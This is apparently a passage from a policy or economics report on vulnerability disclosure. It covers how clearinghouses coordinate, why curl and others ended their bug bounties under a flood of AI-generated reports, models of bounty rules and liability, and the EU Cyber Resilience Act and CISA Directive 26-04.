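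It is difficult for clearinghouses to compare reports safely. They could exchange hashes of reports, like those Anthropic publishes, but any change in wording produces a completely different hash, so two descriptions of one flaw would not match. They could exchange the reports themselves, but then each flaw would be stored in five places instead of one. It would be better to make one clearinghouse responsible for each project and have the others forward everything about that project to it. Duplicate reports would then end up in the same place, wherever they were first submitted.

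Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would drop the federal clearinghouse altogether. He thinks private companies are doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

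Some of the overlap is only apparent. When a subscriber to a security mailing list worried that Akrites would repeat the work of the distros list, Coopersmith (2026) replied that the two operate at different stages. Akrites intends to receive, check and repair flaws before coordinating their disclosure, while the distros list handles only finished fixes. Coopersmith hoped that Akrites would send its fixes through the distros list, but had not yet heard from Akrites directly. Akrites and Gold Eagle may find it easier to work together because Akrites is building its platform on VINCE, the software that receives Gold Eagle's reports.

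## Bounties, liability and product law

Bounties give people a reason to look for flaws, and liability and product law can give companies a reason to fix them. Clearinghouses can sort reports, but they can't change people's reasons for sending them or for delaying repairs.

### Paying the first finder

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine flaw. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets the money. This suits a best-shot good, because the sponsor pays only once for each discovery. A bounty also gives finders an alternative to selling the flaw to an attacker.

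The curl project opened its bounty in April 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and paid researchers $84,260, or about $1,220 per award (Stenberg 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). The bounty was a cheap way to find dozens of flaws, since the same money would have bought only about 560 hours of expert time at $150 an hour.

Bug bounties worked because a report took effort to write. Few people would spend ten hours on a report with a 1% chance of earning $1,220. But if an AI tool produces one for $5, say, any report with a chance above about 0.4% is worth sending. At a 0.5% chance, 200 reports cost the sender $1,000 and bring in $1,220 on average. If the maintainers need an hour to reject each invalid report, they lose about 200 hours, while the sender makes $220. Paying only the first finder also encourages people to send reports before checking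 them. When ten people find the same flaw, the project pays one of them but has to read all ten reports.

Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, and the number of reports fell sharply. GitHub's system suited the team badly, so in March curl went back to HackerOne, a company that runs bounty platforms, still without offering rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

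By April, reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and curl was confirming 15–16% of them, a rate at least as high as before the flood of AI reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) adds that junk reports had stopped being a problem. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent poor reports in the hope of a payout, but AI models improved in the same months, so the decision can't explain all of the change. The episode does show that curl no longer has to pay people to find vulnerabilities.

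### Bounties that stopped and bounties that changed

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, has used pooled donations to pay for flaws in open-source software since 2013. It paid only after the maintainers had fixed and published the flaw, and gave 20% of the money to the project. That is better than paying for reports alone, but the project's share is small for the work involved. If a finder gets $1,220, the project gets $305. At curl's earlier confirmation rate, its maintainers would read six or seven reports for each such payment. If each report took four hours, they would earn about $12 an hour, not counting the time spent writing fixes.

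HackerOne paused new submissions to a bounty programme on 27 March, saying that the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had shifted (HackerOne, 2026). The programme had not reopened by June. Node.js had relied on its funding since 2016 and had to pause its own bounty as a result, because the volunteer project has no budget for one. Curl, by contrast, gave up its bounty to protect its maintainers' time.

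In October, Google stopped accepting most reports to its open-source bug bounty until 2027 because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. In 2025, the programme rewarded 62 of 192 reports, paying just under $330,000 in total, according to heise's *Google*.

Other companies have kept their bounties but changed the payouts. GitHub (2026) pays $10,000 for a critical flaw in its public programme and at least $30,000 in an invitation-only programme for researchers with a good record. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they establish a record. Google has cut some awards for Android and Chrome but says it expects total payments to rise in 2026 (Security Affairs, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). OpenAI raised its top award in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI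 raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Large prizes for difficult flaws make sense if common AI models already find the easy ones.

### Deposits and other obstacles

Cantina, another bounty platform, takes a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam and returns it if the report is wrong but sent in good faith. In the example above, suppose senders forfeit $100 for each junk report. Sending a report is then profitable only if it has more than an 8% chance of success, so maintainers would have to read at most about 13 reports per real flaw, compared with up to 244 without the deposit. But someone still has to judge which reports were sent in good faith, and a user who only wants to help may be unwilling to pay a deposit.

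Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model the harm such rules can do. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Deposits, limits on submissions and demands for a working attack all count as one cost of taking part, which researchers pay and attackers don't. Researchers join until their expected gain just covers this cost, so a higher cost means fewer researchers. The vendor's expected cost is

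*K*(*m* · *P<sub>b</sub>* · *D* + *n* · *P<sub>e</sub>* · *B*) + *βnα*

*K* is the probability that a severe flaw remains in the released product. There are *m* attackers and *n* researchers. *P<sub>b</sub>* is the chance that a given attacker finds the flaw first, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the chance that a given researcher does. *D* is the damage from an attack, *B* the bounty and *α* each researcher's effort. The last term is the cost of triage, where *β* is the burden per unit of search effort.

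In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 while the bounty stays the same.

| Triage burden *β* | Vendor's cost before | Vendor's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 |

The vendor breaks even at a *β* of about 0.211. Below that, the extra damage from attackers exceeds the savings on triage and bounties. The threshold falls to 0.118 if an attack does a third as much damage, so obstacles are more dangerous for vendors that would suffer more damage from an attack. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its bounty after the rules change never gains from the change, because it could have reduced the number of reports by paying less.

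A real vendor can't use these thresholds to decide what to do, because *β* isn't a cost in dollars and the other values are illustrative. More seriously, the model contains no junk reports, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, so it includes the harm of driving away good researchers but not the main benefit the rules are supposed to bring. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, which RAND's data give some reason to doubt.

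In the model, each remaining researcher has fewer rivals, so their chance of being first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% even while attackers win more of the races. A platform could easily miss the attackers' gains because success rates per researcher improve.

### Paying for fixes and for triage

Google suggests that people excluded from its open-source bounty try its Patch Rewards programme. Under the *Patch Rewards Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, developers could claim $100 to $15,000 for a security improvement once a project had accepted it and kept it in the code for a month. Google preferred changes that prevent many flaws, such as rewriting risky code in a safer language, and considered fixes for single flaws case by case. Maintainers could claim for their own patches.

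Paying for accepted fixes rewards the work of fixing bugs, which curl's bounty left to the maintainers. But it doesn't compensate maintainers for rejecting bad patches, which AI tools can produce in large numbers. Google limits each person to three patches a month and sometimes splits the reward with the maintainers. A guaranteed share for reviewers would be better, since they have to do the work whether or not Google splits the reward.

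Companies that send many reports could also pay maintainers to read them. At $150 an hour and four hours per report, Anthropic would have owed $3.1 million for the 5,087 reports it had sent by November, about two and a half times what OpenAI spent on computing for its kernel search. The $600 fee would also give senders a strong reason to check each report first. If it applied only to large scans, a student who finds a single flaw would not have to pay it.

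The March grants that OpenSSF helps manage already pay for some triage, but the donors' contributions don't depend on how many reports they send, so the grants don't discourage poor reports.

### Making someone liable

A company that neglects its software may lose less from an attack than its customers do. Liability can make it count their losses too.

In the earlier two-company example, a working system is worth 12 to company 1 and 8 to company 2, and effort costs 1 per unit. Under total effort, company 1 supplies ln 12 units and ignores company 2's benefit. Varian shows that fining company 1 the amount of company 2's loss, 8, whenever the system fails would correct this. Company 1's expected payoff becomes

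12*P* − 8(1 − *P*) − *x*<sub>1</sub> = 20*P* − 8 − *x*<sub>1</sub>

It now acts as if a working system were worth 20 to it, so it supplies ln 20 units, the social optimum, and the probability of success rises from 0.917 to 0.95. (Varian's paper prints the fine with a plus sign, which would reduce effort to ln 4, but the condition derived from it is correct.)

In general, the fine should equal everyone else's losses and fall on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply (the "least-cost avoider" in law). Under strict liability, a court gives this money to company 2 as compensation, whether or not company 1 was careless. Company 2 then gets 8 whether or not the system works, so it makes no effort. This does no harm under total effort, because company 2 makes no effort at the optimum either. But if the compensation were more than 8, company 2 would want the system to fail.

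Under best shot, paying the fine to company 2 helps. If the state keeps the fine, company 2 may still supply ln 8 while company 1 free rides, because company 1 gets 9.5 by free riding and only 8.0 by supplying ln 20 itself. If company 2 receives the fine, it stops supplying effort, and company 1 has to supply ln 20.

Under weakest link, strict liability is disastrous. Company 2 again makes no effort, so the minimum is zero and the system never works. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and any company that falls short pays for the other's losses. Here the right level is ln 10, or 2.30 units each. If company 1 meets it, company 2's choices look like this:

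| Company 2's effort | Benefit | Expected damages | Cost of effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 8 | 7.00 | 1.50 | 2.08 | 3.42 |
| ln 10 (due care) | 7.20 | 0 | 2.30 | 4.90 |
| ln 12 | 7.20 | 0 | 2.48 | 4.72 |

Without liability, company 2 would stop at ln 8, but with liability it is better off taking due care. Varian notes that a negligence rule works however efforts combine, and that a legal standard also lets each company know what to expect of the others. The Vienna experiment suggests that knowing what to expect matters most under weakest link. But courts must know enough about costs and benefits to set the right standard.

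### The volunteer and the vendor

The least-cost avoider of a flaw in an open-source component may be a volunteer who has no money to pay damages. Suppose a working component is worth 1 to its author, while its users lose 20 if it fails. With a fine of 20 for failure, the author would choose ln 21, or 3.04, units of effort. The expected benefit and the expected fine would both be 0.95, leaving the author with a net loss of 3.04 from the effort. The author would do better to stop publishing the component, which would deprive users of it. Paying the author 20 whenever the component works produces the same effort and gives the author an expected net gain of 16.96.

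Making vendors liable avoids this problem, because they earn money from the software and can pay its author to maintain it. Paying for one upstream repair is also much cheaper for them than each making its own. If the author could repair a flaw in four hours and each of 1,000 vendors would need ten, separate repairs would take 10,000 hours in total.

But vendors would still free ride on one another. In the earlier example with 100 companies that each value the component at 8, voluntary effort leaves a 1 in 8 chance of failure. If liability to customers raises each company's stake to 80, the chance falls to 1 in 80, but the new optimum would be 1 in 8,000.

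The vendor is clearly the least-cost avoider for some precautions. Only the vendor can ship a repaired product to its customers, and it can turn off a risky feature they don't need.

### European product law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts most duties on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices under their own name. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, giving an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The requirement also covers products already on the market.

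Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to list the components in their products, test security regularly, repair flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to take due care in choosing open-source components. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties resemble Varian's due-care standard, except that authorities can enforce them before anything fails.

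Article 13(6) of the Act addresses free riding. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and repair it in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code with the maintainer. A company could no longer keep a repair to itself while others stayed exposed. However, if 200 manufacturers scan the same component and find the same flaw, the maintainer may receive 200 reports.

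The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development, but authorities can't fine them. A volunteer who earns nothing from a project is generally neither a manufacturer nor a steward. Lasse Collin would probably have had no duties under the Act for XZ Utils, though the companies that sold products containing it would have had some.

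The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and treats software as a product. It exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the manufacturer but not the volunteers who wrote it.

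The directive also addresses Varian's problem with compensated victims. A court can reduce damages if the victim's negligence contributed to the harm, and the preamble gives failing to install an update as an example. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data. A bank can't recover lost business this way. If a fine in the two-company example covered only 3 of company 2's 8, company 1 would supply ln 15 units instead of ln 20.

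### Flaws that only the manufacturer knows about

Sistany argues that knowing about a flaw does not by itself trigger any law that applies to vendors. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws, fixes 60 and releases the product. Teams tend to make the easy repairs first, so the other 40 probably include more than their share of flaws that require redesigning part of the system. Such design flaws can also be especially useful to attackers. Yet the company has no duty to report any of the 40 to the authorities until somebody exploits one.

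| Law | Who has to act | What starts the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reports to authorities | Manufacturers and, in part, stewards | Attackers exploit the flaw |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repair (from December 2027) | Manufacturers | The manufacturer learns of the flaw |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers | A defect harms someone |
| CISA's Directive 26-04 | US civilian agencies | CISA lists the flaw as exploited, or an agency finds it on a machine |

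Sistany is right about reports to authorities but goes too far about the rest of the Act. Sistany reads the rules that start in 2027 as requiring only that a company have a procedure for handling flaws, not that it fix any particular one before a release. But Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and the Act calls a flaw exploitable if an attacker could use it under practical conditions, even if no one has yet. Article 13(6) also requires a company to report a flaw once it knows of it, though to the maintainer rather than the government.

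The gap Sistany describes is therefore wide until December 2027. After that, the main difficulty will be enforcement. Authorities can demand internal documents to check whether a product complies, but they have to suspect something first. The Act also doesn't define "known", and the Annex I rule depends partly on the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

A duty to fix known flaws could also discourage companies from looking for them. Sistany calls this a "tax on looking". The objection goes back to Rescorla. Sistany suggests that an outsider, such as an auditor, should keep a record of what companies find, and predicts that without one, companies under such a duty will report finding fewer flaws. That prediction can be tested from December 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act. The effect may be small, because the Act also requires regular testing. AI search is also cheap, so outsiders will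 probably find the flaws that a company chooses not to look for.

### Directive 26-04

Sistany finds one exception to the pattern in CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, which sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to deal with flaws in the systems they run. The deadline depends on whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and how much damage it could do. Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets every criterion, and can leave the least urgent flaws until the machine's next major upgrade.

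The time limit starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws or when the agency records it on a machine, whichever comes first. CISA can enforce the limit because agencies' systems automatically send it their scan results, so it can see if an agency scans less.

The directive is a useful model for installing updates, but it doesn't cover the 40 vulnerabilities in Sistany's argument. Agencies' scanners mostly look for missing updates, wrong settings and published flaws, and they can't detect a flaw that only the vendor knows about. The directive works more like a due-care standard for users, with public deadlines. That suits a weakest-link problem, although an internal machine waiting for its next upgrade may still help an attacker who is already in the network.

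The directive could affect vendors through purchasing, since agencies have to review their contracts. Sistany suggests that buyers ask vendors what share of known flaws they fixed before each release. A vendor that found 100 flaws and fixed 60 would report 60%. But if it scanned less, and found and fixed only the 60 easy ones, it could report 100% for a product with the same remaining flaws, so the contract should also require the vendor to disclose what it scanned and how.
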